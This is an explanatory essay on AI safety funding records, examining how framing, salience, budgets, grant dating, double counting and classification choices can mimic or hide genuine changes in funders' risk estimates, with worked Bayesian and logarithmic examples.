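# Separating framing effects from genuine risk updates in AI safety funding data

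## What separates a framing effect from a change in beliefs about risk?

AI safety funding is the money that foundations, individual donors, companies and governments spend on preventing serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. It pays for technical research on keeping AI systems under control, for work on law and policy, and for bringing new people into both. This funding has grown quickly. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in 2026 by Coefficient Giving, the field's largest private funder, reports commitments (money promised to recipients, often for several years) of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, with more than $1 billion expected in 2026. AI systems improved a great deal over the same period, and public warnings such as the extinction statement of May 2023 changed how people talked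 about the danger. A funder who learns that the danger is greater than it had supposed will probably spend more. A funder whose beliefs haven't changed may also spend more because it now hears about the danger every day and in starker words. A grant database shows a recipient, a sum and a date in either case, so the two entries look alike.

Most private money for AI safety comes from a small number of very rich people. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, recommends grants mainly on behalf of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Meta. It accounts for more than two-thirds of the 2025 giving listed in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum whose figures are often best guesses. Longview Philanthropy advises other large donors, and most of the money it moves comes through those recommendations. Jaan Tallinn funds the Survival and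 Flourishing Fund, and Eric and Wendy Schmidt fund Schmidt Sciences, which supports academic research. Smaller funds such as Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund support individuals and new projects. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, gave the field nothing in 2025 and may give $250 million in 2026, by the bulletin's estimate. Governments also fund the field, including through the AI safety institutes of the United States, Britain and Japan.

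### Framing, salience and evidence

In the textbook framing effect, people choose differently when the wording changes but the facts do not. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, while the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the certain option. Another 155 students read about the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die, and under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 per cent of this group chose the certain option. Researchers call this equivalency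 framing. The two descriptions are logically equivalent, so the difference in choices cannot come from a difference in information.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the reversal to the way people evaluate gambles. People judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, and they tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and take risks when they stand to lose. They also multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight, which rises with the outcome's probability but is not itself a probability. Small probabilities get more weight than they warrant, and on this account cutting a danger from 1 per cent to zero should appeal more than cutting it from 2 per cent to 1. When people have to judge the probabilities themselves, ambiguity and vagueness may also shift the weights. A person can therefore act more strongly on a risk without changing their estimate of its probability.

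Public arguments about AI differ from the disease problem because they don't give equivalent descriptions of one set of facts. A speaker who compares AI with nuclear weapons emphasizes different considerations from one who compares it with the printing press, and the audience then gives the emphasized considerations more weight. Political scientists call this emphasis framing, and Dennis Chong and James Druckman's 2007 review *Framing Theory* is a much-cited account of it. Emphasis framing is harder to isolate than equivalency framing because an emphasis can carry information. Someone who had never considered that AI might resemble a weapon may learn something from the comparison.

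Agenda-setting, a term from media research, means that coverage of an issue raises the importance people attach to it, whatever the coverage leads them to believe about it. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2010) describes a stock-market case that shows how much attention can move prices. On 28 November 1997, the journal Nature and the New York Times, on page A28, reported results suggesting that a drug patented by the company EntreMed might cure a type of cancer. EntreMed's share price rose by 28 per cent. Five months later, the New York Times ran an almost identical article on its front page, with no new hard information, and the shares returned 330 per cent in a day. Biotech companies as a whole returned 7.5 per cent. EntreMed's price did not fall back to its earlier level over the following year.

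DellaVigna and Gentzkow allow that the episode has several interpretations. One that matters a good deal for AI safety funding is that investors who had missed page A28 learned something new in May 1998. Whether a news story adds evidence depends on what the reader already knew. A funder that employs AI specialists has probably seen most of what a newspaper would report, so a front-page story affects it almost entirely by drawing its attention to the subject. For a donor new to the subject, the same story may be the first evidence of any kind.

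A framing effect is a change in a decision that comes from how someone describes or emphasises a risk, while the evidence about it stays the same. Salience is how much attention a risk gets, whatever its judged probability. A risk update is a change in the judged probability, severity or timing of harm, made in response to evidence.

Bayes' rule gives the standard for what such a response should be. It multiplies the odds a person assigned to a hypothesis beforehand (the prior odds) by a likelihood ratio:

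new odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. If evidence is twice as likely when AI is dangerous as when it is safe, its ratio is 2. A rewording that adds no information has a ratio of 1, so reading it would not change a perfect Bayesian's beliefs.

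Economists who study persuasion make a related distinction. In what DellaVigna and Gentzkow call belief-based models, a message changes behaviour by changing what the receiver thinks is true, while in preference-based models it changes behaviour independently of belief. One of their examples of preference-based persuasion is an experiment in which a South African lender varied its mailings to past customers. Including a photograph of an attractive woman raised loan take-up about as much as cutting the monthly interest rate by two percentage points, although the photograph contained almost no information about the loan.

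Some framing effects change beliefs rather than preferences. DellaVigna and Gentzkow point out that framing, salience and attention can influence how people form beliefs. A vivid account of a catastrophe may lead a donor to raise her estimate of its probability from 5 to 10 per cent even though it tells her nothing new. She would report the higher estimate sincerely in a survey, but by the definitions above the change is still a framing effect, because no evidence prompted it. Researchers who showed that beliefs rose along with funding would therefore still have to establish what raised them.

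### A bookkeeping model

A simple set of accounts helps to keep the possible causes apart. Suppose that a funder's yearly spending on AI safety, F, is the product of six quantities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and the change in log funding is then the sum of six changes:

Δ ln F = Δ ln B + Δ ln R + Δ ln U + Δ ln T + Δ ln N + Δ ln S

| Term | What it stands for | How to classify a rise in it |
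|---|---|---|
| Budget (B) | Money the funder has available to give | Neither a framing effect nor a risk update |
| Perceived risk (R) | Judged probability and severity of harm | A risk update, if evidence caused it |
| Urgency (U) | How soon the funder thinks it must act | A risk update, if evidence about timing caused it |
| Tractability (T) | How much a further dollar can achieve | Neither |
| Room (N) | The need that other funders leave unmet | Neither |
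| Salience weight (S) | Extra weight that comes from attention or presentation alone | A framing effect |

Half of this list is close to the funders' own vocabulary. In *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, Open Philanthropy's chief executive names importance, neglectedness and tractability as the criteria by which it chooses its causes (Berger, 2024). For the room term, he says the organisation assumes that returns to funding are logarithmic where clear data are missing. If a field receives X dollars in total, the good done is a × ln X for some constant a, and the next dollar does a/X. If X falls by 1 per cent, the next dollar does about 1 per cent more good. After the FTX Future Fund, a big donor to work on catastrophic risks, collapsed in late 2022, Open Philanthropy cut its forecast of future money for that work by more than half. Under this rule, it expected a marginal dollar to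 achieve more than twice as much, which did not require anyone to think AI more dangerous.

Budgets can change just as much. Berger reports that Open Philanthropy's available assets fell by roughly half during 2022, largely because of Meta's share price, and by March 2024 were about 25 per cent below their level at the end of 2021. They had therefore grown by about half from their low point, which adds 0.41 to the logarithm of the budget over the same months in which the public warnings appeared. New donors also increase budgets. In 2025 Coefficient Giving more than doubled the money it directed from donors other than Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, to over $200 million.

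More recently, the budget term has become tied to AI itself. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, linked the next wave of safety money to the stock-market listings of AI companies. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, has since gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) values its co-founders' pledge to give away 80 per cent of their equity at $112 billion at the listing price. How much of that will go to AI safety is unknown. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of the wealth of established funders such as Tallinn and Moskovitz also depends on AI. If he is right, the release of a model with new capabilities might raise both a funder's wealth and its estimate of the danger in the same week. These would still be separate causes of a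 change in funding, but yearly totals would not be enough to distinguish them.

The model is a rough approximation. It has no term for staff, although Coefficient Giving describes staff time as its main constraint, so a funder's wish to spend more may show up in its grants a year or two late. The logarithmic rule also doesn't imply that a single funder's spending is strictly proportional to perceived risk. Suppose a field receives $100 million a year, $60 million from one funder and $40 million from others. If that funder spends until the next dollar does just enough good to clear its bar, it will aim for a total for the whole field that is proportional to perceived risk. If perceived risk rises to 1.9 times its earlier level and the other funders' spending stays the same, the target becomes $190 million, and the funder's own share has to grow from $60 million to $150 million, or 2.5 times.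 The sum of logarithms is useful for sorting explanations, but not for estimating precise magnitudes.

A hypothetical example shows why funding totals alone cannot distinguish a framing effect from a change in beliefs about risk. Suppose a funder thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that AI causes a catastrophe, which is odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 doubles those odds to about 0.105, a probability of about 9.5 per cent. If funding is proportional to perceived risk and nothing else changes, it rises to about 1.9 times its original level (an increase of 0.64 in its natural logarithm). Now suppose instead that the funder sees no new evidence and still believes 5 per cent, but a year of headlines leads it to give the problem 1.9 times as much weight relative to its other causes. Funding again rises to about 1.9 times its original level. Any combination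 of the two changes whose factors multiply to 1.9 has the same effect, such as a 1.38-fold increase in both perceived risk and the weight given to the problem.

Comparing funders who were more and less worried beforehand could help distinguish the two explanations, but only with a separate measure of attention. If funders are updating their beliefs, the proportional effect of a given piece of evidence depends on the prior. A funder who already put the risk at 50 per cent would move to about 67 per cent on the same likelihood ratio of 2, and its funding would rise only 1.3 times. Less worried funders should therefore increase their spending by a larger proportion. A salience weight need not vary with the prior. However, funders who were already worried were mostly also paying attention already, so headlines could increase their attention less. Both explanations therefore predict a smaller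 increase in spending among these funders.

### What an expert statement adds

The extinction statement, published by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, is a single sentence that calls the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It contains no data or argument, but its signatures show that well-informed people are worried. Their worry is evidence of risk if such people are more likely to express worry when there is something to worry about. Someone who gave more money because of the statement may therefore have been responding to evidence rather than presentation. The likelihood ratio of a signature is the probability that this person would sign if the risk were serious, divided by the probability that she would sign if it were not.

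Some signatures should therefore count for far more than others. A researcher who has warned about AI for twenty years would have signed in either case, so her ratio is near 1. The signature of a prominent researcher who used to dismiss the subject is stronger evidence. DellaVigna and Gentzkow describe the same pattern in newspaper endorsements during the 2000 American presidential election. A surprising endorsement of the Democratic candidate in Denver persuaded an estimated 6.5 per cent of the voters still open to persuasion, while an unsurprising one from the New York Times persuaded 2 per cent, an effect that was not statistically significant.

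It is easy to read too much into the number of signatures. Suppose, again for illustration, that each signature has a likelihood ratio of 1.1. Seven independent signatures would have a combined ratio of 1.1 to the seventh power, or about 1.95, which would raise the 5 per cent estimate in the earlier example to 9.3 per cent. But if all seven people are worried because they read the same paper, their signatures are in effect one piece of evidence, and the estimate should rise only to about 5.5 per cent. Persuasion researchers recognise this double-counting of repeated information as a failing. A list of signatures also leaves out everyone who declined to sign, so it cannot show what share of experts agree. A funder who moved from 5 to 9.3 per cent because of seven signatures prompted by the same paper would have combined a small risk update with a large error, and the grant record would show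 only the total change.

Professional funders may be less prone to this than the public. In research reviewed by DellaVigna and Gentzkow, large institutional investors did not respond to "buy" recommendations from analysts whose employers also did business with the recommended company, while small investors took the recommendations at face value. By analogy, a specialist grantmaker should discount a warning based on what it already knows about the people behind it. Open Philanthropy already knew the Center for AI Safety well because, as Berger notes, the center was one of its grantees. It was presumably familiar with the arguments too, so only the list of names could still have surprised it.

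The statement also drew attention to the danger, and a sensible funder ought to respond to some effects of that attention even if its estimate of the danger stays the same. For example, a policy institute might draft rules for testing AI models. The draft goes unused while legislators have no interest in the subject. Once the subject is in the news, they ask for the draft, and the same grant achieves far more. Berger saw such a change between 2022 and early 2024, and pointed to new legislation, high-level international meetings and a wider Overton window, the range of ideas that people treat as politically possible. If a dollar now accomplishes 1.9 times as much, a funder whose estimate stays at 5 per cent has good reason to spend 1.9 times as much, which gives the example a third route to the same total.

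The funder's response belongs under tractability, even though the chain of causes began with how somebody described a risk. That description may have had a framing effect on the legislators, but the funder is responding to the fact that they will now read the draft, and ignoring that would be a mistake. The salience weight is for a funder that spends more because the subject is widely discussed, when its grants will achieve no more than they did before.

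Attention can also have the opposite effect. If publicity had attracted enough new donors to double the field's total funding, the logarithmic rule would have halved the room term, cancelling out a doubling of tractability. Berger did not think that had happened by March 2024. People were discussing the risk far more, but he still saw little other philanthropic money going to it.

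## What do AI safety funding records show, and what do they leave out?

No public ledger covers AI safety funding as a whole. Foundations publish lists of their own grants, governments announce programmes, and volunteers combine these into yearly totals. The published sums also describe different stages of giving. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes, approved agreements for more than $750 million, and paid out nearly $200 million, according to Inside Philanthropy figures repeated in the *AI safety funder bulletin*. A total based on its commitments would be about four times one based on its payments, and both would be accurate.

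The table below separates commitments from recommendations, payments and forecasts. A recommendation is a sum that an adviser or selection process proposes to a donor, who may still change it. A payment is money that has left the funder's account, and a forecast is a plan for money that nobody has promised yet. Most of the recent figures come from the bulletin's edition of 1 November 2026, and most of the older ones come from Stephen McAleese, who built the longest series on the field. Some rows overlap, so adding them all would count some money twice.

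| Funder and basis of the figures | Amount by year ($ million unless marked) | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, early version of McAleese's data | 2014: 0; 2015: 1.2; 2016: 6.6; 2017: 43.2; 2018: 4.3; 2019: 63.8; 2020: 19.6; 2021: 90.8; 2022: 118.7 | Commitment |
| Open Philanthropy, McAleese's later estimate | 2023: about 46 | Commitment |
| Coefficient Giving (the same funder, renamed in November 2025), own totals | 2024: 168; 2025: 351 | Commitment |
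| Coefficient Giving, own outlook | 2026: over 1,000 | Forecast |
| Coefficient Giving, two funds in its public database | 2025: 409; 2026 so far: 287 | Commitment |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), all causes | 2019–22: about 43 in total; 2023: 33; 2024: 41; 2025: 35; 2026: 64 | Recommendation |
| Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), all causes | 2017–22: about 20 in total; 2023: 6.7; 2024: 5 to 6; 2025: 1.2; 2026: 0.7 to 1.5 | Payment |
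| FTX Future Fund | February to August 2022: 32 | Commitment |
| Longview Philanthropy | 2024: about 30 or less; 2025: over 60 | Recommendation |
| Longview Philanthropy, a target it has since taken down | 2026: 200 | Forecast |
| British government, Foundation Model Taskforce | 2023: £100 million | Commitment |
| US National Science Foundation | 2023: 10; 2024: 10 | Commitment |

The combined figures for the early years of SFF and the LTFF are approximate, calculated by subtracting the later years' amounts from each fund's lifetime total.

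Forecasts are the least reliable funding data. The Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated that its 2026 rounds would distribute $20 million to $40 million in total. By October it expected its main round alone to distribute $63.64 million, with three smaller rounds still to come.

### How McAleese built his series

McAleese added up, by year, the AI safety grants in the databases of Open Philanthropy and other large funds. He counted work on reducing risks from advanced AI, especially existential risks, and left out work on fairness, privacy, disinformation and labour market effects. His main chart covers the big specialist funds but mostly omits small funds, academic grants, individual donors and AI companies' own safety teams, so he regards its totals as conservative.

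Several of McAleese's decisions have a large effect on the result. He stopped counting FTX Future Fund grants at 1 August 2022, because recipients had to return many of the later ones in the bankruptcy. He also left out a $665 million cryptocurrency donation that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, received in 2021. The bulletin's rows for 2025 add up to about $566 million, so counting that gift in 2021 would make 2021 a bigger year than 2025. The institute is paying the money out slowly, with grants of $7.08 million in 2025. Leaving the gift out is reasonable for a series about grants, but someone studying what donors gave up, and when, would have to include it.

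About half of the LTFF's money came from Open Philanthropy, including $3.1 million in 2023, so he subtracted those grants from Open Philanthropy's total to avoid counting them twice. His totals for 2023 were about $46 million from Open Philanthropy and about $30 million from SFF.

The table's yearly figures for 2014 to 2022 come from a comment on McAleese's work, written before the end of 2023, and appear to cover only Open Philanthropy. Funding fell by 90% between 2017 and 2018 and then rose fifteenfold in 2019, long before the public warnings of 2023. McAleese attributes such swings to large multi-year grants. Given this volatility, a tripling of funding in some later year would not by itself give a researcher much reason to look for a special cause.

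The early figures also don't match his later ones. The early figures for 2017 to 2022 add up to $340 million, but his later text gives about $336 million for Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving since 2017, apparently including 2023. He probably narrowed the category or corrected the data in between. If the two versions are read as one series, Open Philanthropy's giving fell by about 60 per cent in the year of the extinction statement, but some of that fall may come from the change of version.

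### Why the two series cannot be joined

McAleese's $46 million for 2023 and Coefficient Giving's $168 million for 2024 measure different things, so they don't show that the largest funder almost quadrupled its spending in the year after the warnings. McAleese selected grants from a public database using his own definition of AI safety. Coefficient Giving added up its internal commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, including any that had not reached the database. Joining the two series would require at least one year measured both ways, so that one series could be rescaled to match the other.

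The records for 2025 suggest how large such a correction might be. In the public database, Coefficient's Navigating Transformative AI Fund lists 189 grants worth $324.3 million for that year. Coefficient's own total for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding is $351 million, which is more than that entire fund. Adding a second fund, GCR (global catastrophic risks) Opportunities, brings the total in the bulletin to $409.3 million. Compared with $168 million in 2024, these totals imply that Coefficient's funding grew by between 93 and 144 per cent, depending on which one is used.

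### What a date in the database means

Grant databases hold little information about time. DataHub's *Open Philanthropy Grants*, a copy of the funder's public file, has five columns: grant name, recipient, focus area, amount and date. It has no column for how long the money should last.

McAleese's example of the problem is a grant of about $11 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)* gives an award date of January 2021 and an amount, since updated, of $11,955,246. The grant runs for five years, so an even spread gives

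$11,955,246 ÷ 5 = $2,391,049 a year

The 2021 grant renewed a five-year grant from August 2016, which Open Philanthropy's *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* lists as $5,555,550, or $1,111,110 a year. Spread evenly over their terms, the two grants give the center steady support that roughly doubles in 2021. Counted by award date, they show $5.6 million in 2016, nothing for four years, $12 million in 2021 and nothing after that. Anyone using award dates to compare the two years before 2023 with the two years after would see this support disappear just as the warnings arrived. Spreading the money evenly is an assumption, since a new research center may spend slowly at first, but it is much closer to how the grants were meant to be used.

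Some of the largest grants of 2026 also look smaller when spread over their terms. Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Together the grants come to at least $138 million in one year if counted by award date, but about $58 million a year while both run if spread evenly. If a funder in a hurry starts making longer grants, its yearly total by award date will grow faster than the work it funds.

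Funders also change old entries. Open Philanthropy updated the amount of the CHAI grant in April 2024 but left the award date as January 2021. If the update reflected extra money, the database now dates a decision made after the extinction statement to more than two years before it. A smaller grant, for internships at the center, changed more. Open Philanthropy's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative CHAI Internships* listed $500,000 over two years. Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*, which reproduces a later version of the funder's text, lists $1,050,000 and an update in May 2025.

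The decision to make a grant comes before any of these dates. According to Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process*, an investigation typically takes one to three months, or four to six for complex and multi-year grants, and internal approval often takes another week or two. In 2024 the median time from formal approval to payment was 22 days for American nonprofits and 76 days for universities abroad. A simple grant to an American nonprofit would therefore take about two to four months from the start of the investigation to payment, and a multi-year grant to a foreign university about seven to nine. If the investigation for such a multi-year grant had begun the day after the extinction statement, the university would have received the money between late December 2023 and late February 2024, after the Bletchley summit. A large grant paid in June 2023 had probably been under discussion since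 the previous winter.

These delays have recently become shorter. Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. Faster decisions raise a year's total even if the funder starts no more grants than before. Suppose a funder begins the same number of investigations every month, and over one year the time to an award falls from six months to one. That year's awards then come from 17 months of investigations, so the total rises by about 42 per cent before returning to its old level. Coefficient's expected growth in 2026 is far larger than this, but an effect of that size could hide a modest response to a public event.

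Grant rounds are slower and produce a single date for many decisions. SFF closed applications for its main 2026 round on 22 April and published the recommendations on 30 September. The records don't show when its recommenders learned anything new between those dates.

### Late and revised entries

A year's total keeps changing after the year ends. Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants* says that entries typically appear within a few months of a grant, or later if the recipient wants to announce it first. The bulletin reports that the 2025 figure for the GCR Opportunities Fund fell from $97 million to $85 million in the two weeks to 1 October 2026, so Coefficient seems to re-date or reclassify grants as well as add them.

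These delays made funding appear to fall in 2026 when it had risen steeply. The bulletin's November edition reported $286.9 million of 2026 grants in the two Coefficient funds. That ten-month total implies about $344 million for the full year, about 16 per cent less than the $409 million recorded for 2025. But Coefficient says it committed $352 million in August alone. At least three of the year's large grants were still missing from the database: $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, the $70 million for Redwood and the $10 million for Tsimerman's institute. Together they are worth about as much as all 75 grants that the Navigating Transformative AI Fund had listed for the year.

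The LTFF's records have gaps that go back much further. Its public database lists 700 grants worth $30.6 million, but a payout chart kept by EA Funds, the LTFF's parent organisation, counts 823 grants worth $35.5 million. The database total for 2026 more than doubled in two weeks, to $0.69 million, when seven grants from the first quarter appeared, but the chart already showed $1.52 million. *Historical EA funding data* (2025), a series on the wider effective altruism movement, had a similar problem and revised some of its conclusions after adding more data.

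### Counting the same money twice

Money for AI safety often passes through several organisations before anyone spends it. In 2025 Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that began making grants on a large scale in 2026. A dollar from that grant could appear under Coefficient in 2025 and again under BlueDot in 2026. According to the bulletin, such overlaps can occur but are too small to change the overall picture. They matter more within a single fund or round.

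The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) second round of 2023 is one such case. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* puts the total at $21.29 million, including $9.62 million organised by Lightspeed Grants, a separate programme with the same main donor, Jaan Tallinn. Adding Lightspeed's own list to SFF's would count that money twice and inflate the round by 45 per cent. Comparing SFF's total with earlier rounds without mentioning Lightspeed would make the merger of two programmes look like growth.

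Governments and private donors also fund each other's programmes. Open Philanthropy provided $5 million of the $20 million that the US National Science Foundation announced for 2023 and 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of over £27 million whose backers include Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and OpenAI. The backers haven't published their individual shares, so the total can't be split into public and private money.

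Manifund tries to bring these records together in a database called Trace, which covered $3.5 billion and more than 4,900 grants by November 2026. Trace draws on funders' lists, tax filings and recipients' disclosures, and the same gift can appear in all three. Manifund's staff also fill gaps with guesses. For the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, a pooled fund for urgent projects, Trace estimates a total of $47 million but can itemise only 9 per cent of it, so a year-by-year chart of that fund mostly reflects the staff's guesses.

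### Money that no grant list contains

Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages* explains that the funder withheld grants where publicity might endanger recipients, help their political opponents prepare, or breach their privacy. The funder published almost all its other grants. The reasons for withholding probably apply to political advocacy more often than to university research. If the warnings of 2023 moved money towards advocacy, the public lists would understate the change, and outsiders could not tell by how much.

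Other funders publish very little. The OpenAI Foundation said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which also covers biological and cyber threats. By November it had not released a list of the grants. Longview says it directed over $75 million in 2025, including money for causes other than AI. The $60 million in the table comes from a staff member's post.

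The safety teams inside AI companies are the largest gap in the records, or at least the hardest to measure. McAleese estimated their cost from the outside for DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Conjecture, a smaller company. He guessed the size of each team, multiplied it by a typical salary and doubled the result to cover taxes, offices and computing, which gave about $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. At the time, Anthropic had 164 employees, and the four teams might have had 25 to 95 people in total. The estimate covers only one moment, so it can't show whether the companies spent more on safety after the warnings.

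Government money is easier to find but hard to compare with grants, since an announced budget is a ceiling and officials may take years to spend it. Britain promised £100 million for its Foundation Model Taskforce on 24 April 2023, five weeks before the extinction statement. That was roughly $125 million at the time, well over twice McAleese's figure for Open Philanthropy for all of 2023. A yearly chart that includes governments would therefore show a jump in 2023, but the largest part of that jump could not have been a reaction to the statement. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, announced a $10 million safety fund on 25 October, a week before the Bletchley summit, but recipients got most of that money in 2024 and 2025.

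### Which comparisons over time the records support

Coefficient's figures show that the money it promised to AI safety roughly doubled between 2024 and 2025. This conclusion is firm because both figures come from a single funder, which describes the two years in the same terms. It is less certain how much more its recipients could spend each year, because the totals don't separate one-year grants from longer ones. The $1 billion expected in 2026 also suggests growth, and the August commitments alone make a large increase very likely.

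SFF's total funding went from $33 million in 2023 to $41 million in 2024 and back down to $35 million in 2025, so this fund shows no lasting rise in the two years after the extinction statement. The totals include causes other than AI, but *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigns about 86 per cent of the 2025 money to AI, and the other causes are too small to hide a doubling of AI funding. The total jumped to $64 million in 2026, when Dustin Moskovitz joined Tallinn in funding the main round.

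The LTFF's decline from more than $5 million a year to $1.2 million is weak evidence of how donors saw the risk, because the fund was reorganising and EA Funds closed it in August 2026. By November, BlueDot had made 1,276 grants totalling $9.15 million, almost all in 2026 and many to the kind of individuals the LTFF used to support. Adding up small grants across all funders would give a better picture than following any one fund.

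The largest funder's record is weakest for the years that matter most, 2022 to 2024. Its figures for those three years come from three different counts, so the change from the year before the warnings to the year after them can't be calculated. Someone could fix this by applying one definition to the individual grants of all three years, spreading each grant over its term and attributing the money to the original donor, though grants that stayed private would still be missing.

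Totals for recent years are incomplete because some entries arrive late, so a 2026 total taken in November 2026 should be compared with the 2025 total as it stood in November 2025. That requires dated copies of the databases, because the live versions show only the latest revision. Comparisons by month would also require the date each investigation began, which the public files don't contain.

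## How much of an apparent shift can come from the way grants are classified?

Even with a complete and correctly dated list of grants, somebody has to decide which ones count as AI safety. If those decisions become more inclusive over time, the share of money going to AI safety will appear to rise even if no funder changes its behaviour. With plausible error rates, a classifier that labels about 95 per cent of grants correctly can show a rise of 48 per cent where there was none.

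### What a coder has to decide

The quickest way to classify grants is to use the funder's own categories. Open Philanthropy, for example, gives each grant in its database a single focus area. This method can mislead in cases such as the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA), which trains people in machine learning so that they can work on AI safety.

Open Philanthropy's first grant to ARENA was for $18,800. Three others followed in 2023: $127,350 for the programme itself, $223,569 to Conjecture as its host, and $146,165 to AI Safety Support. Open Philanthropy classified all four, totalling $515,884, under potential risks from advanced AI. Its *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2024) lists a later grant of $318,272 under Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building instead, and the funder put the next grant there too. Good Ventures' *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*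 (2025) dates that next grant to January 2025 and gives a revised amount of $1,037,061.

ARENA was still teaching machine learning to people interested in AI safety. The newer description is, if anything, more explicit about the purpose, since it mentions "contributing directly to AI alignment in technical roles". If the database is filtered for AI risk, support for ARENA appears to stop at half a million dollars, although the descriptions show that it grew to $1.36 million over the next two grants. The category apparently changed between November 2023 and July 2024, just after the Bletchley summit, so a before-and-after comparison using the funder's categories would make an expanding programme look as if it had ended.

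Other AI safety grants sit in the same category, including $189,350 for a mentorship scheme in Open Philanthropy's *Supervised Program for Alignment Research* and $739,105 for the London Initiative for Safe AI, a research center. Counting the whole category as AI safety would also bring in money for other catastrophic risks. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes a fund for work outside the organization's dedicated AI and biosecurity funds, but names advanced AI and bioengineering as the fund's main concerns. Only some of that fund's money belongs in a count of AI safety funding.

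The alternative is to classify each grant by what the project does. This handles ARENA correctly but requires more judgement, as some of Open Philanthropy's other grants show.

| Grant | Amount | Why coders might disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts General Hospital, sepsis in children | $958,130 | An AI system makes the diagnosis, but the project is medical |
| ETH Zürich, benchmark for AI agents that attack other systems' defences | $130,000 | It could count as safety, computer security or a test of capabilities |
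| University of Oxford, protecting advanced AI from cyber theft | $264,666 | The work is security, but the funder files it under AI risk |
| Good Ancestors, Australian policy on catastrophic risks | $580,236 | The description never mentions AI, but the funder files it under AI risk |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation, general support | $3,000,000 | The group campaigns on AI, and not necessarily only on its dangers |

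A search for "AI" would wrongly include the sepsis trial and miss the Australian grant.

General support is even harder to classify because the recipient decides how to use it. The Center for AI Safety received $1.87 million that could pay for research, training or advocacy. RAND, a policy research organisation, received $6 million to spend at the discretion of its president, Jason Matheny, who allocated it to the Technology and Security Policy Center. He divided a separate $5 million gift among several initiatives. Someone classifying grants to measure how much safety work took place should trace the money to its final use. If the aim is to study why the funder gave, it makes more sense to classify the gift by the funder's intent at the time of the decision.

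Coders also have to choose whether to count all of a grant or only a fraction. McAleese's *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* uses fractions for some funds. It estimates that about two-thirds of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants concerned AI safety, and so counts about $4.3 million of the $6.67 million the fund gave in 2023. Applying the same fraction every year would hide any real move towards AI within the fund. Counting grants whole can exaggerate a shift. For example, a coder might count an organisation's grants only if AI takes up more than half of its work. If AI's share of a $10 million organisation then rises from 45 to 55 per cent, the money devoted to AI grows by $1 million, but the count jumps from zero to $10 million.

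Deciding which work counts as AI safety can matter more than all of this. McAleese leaves out fairness and other topics often grouped under AI ethics, but research on robustness (keeping a system reliable when its inputs are unusual or hostile) can fall inside or outside the field. It may prevent a self-driving car from misreading a sign, or help to control a much more capable system. He estimates that academia contributes between $220,000 and $64 million a year beyond the specialist funders, a roughly 290-fold range, and settles on about $1 million. The low end includes only academics connected to effective altruism, the movement behind much of the field's early funding, and the high end adds others whose work is relevant.

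### Four totals for the same funder in 2024

Published totals for Open Philanthropy's spending on AI safety in 2024 range from $28 million to $168 million. Much of the difference comes from how each total defines AI safety spending.

| Source | 2024 total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding* | $28 million | Grants filed under AI risk, minus policy; part of the year |
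| Open Philanthropy, annual review | About $50 million | Technical AI safety research projects |
| McAleese | $63.6 million | AI safety grants selected from the public database |
| Coefficient Giving (the same funder, renamed) | $168 million | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |

The lowest figure comes from *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, a LessWrong post. Its author downloaded the funder's grant list, filtered it by focus area, removed policy grants and sorted the rest by research topic. The author spent a few hours on this, relied mostly on grant names and acknowledged that some labels were wrong. The focus-area filter excluded ARENA's $318,272 from the 2024 total but included ARENA's 2023 grants.

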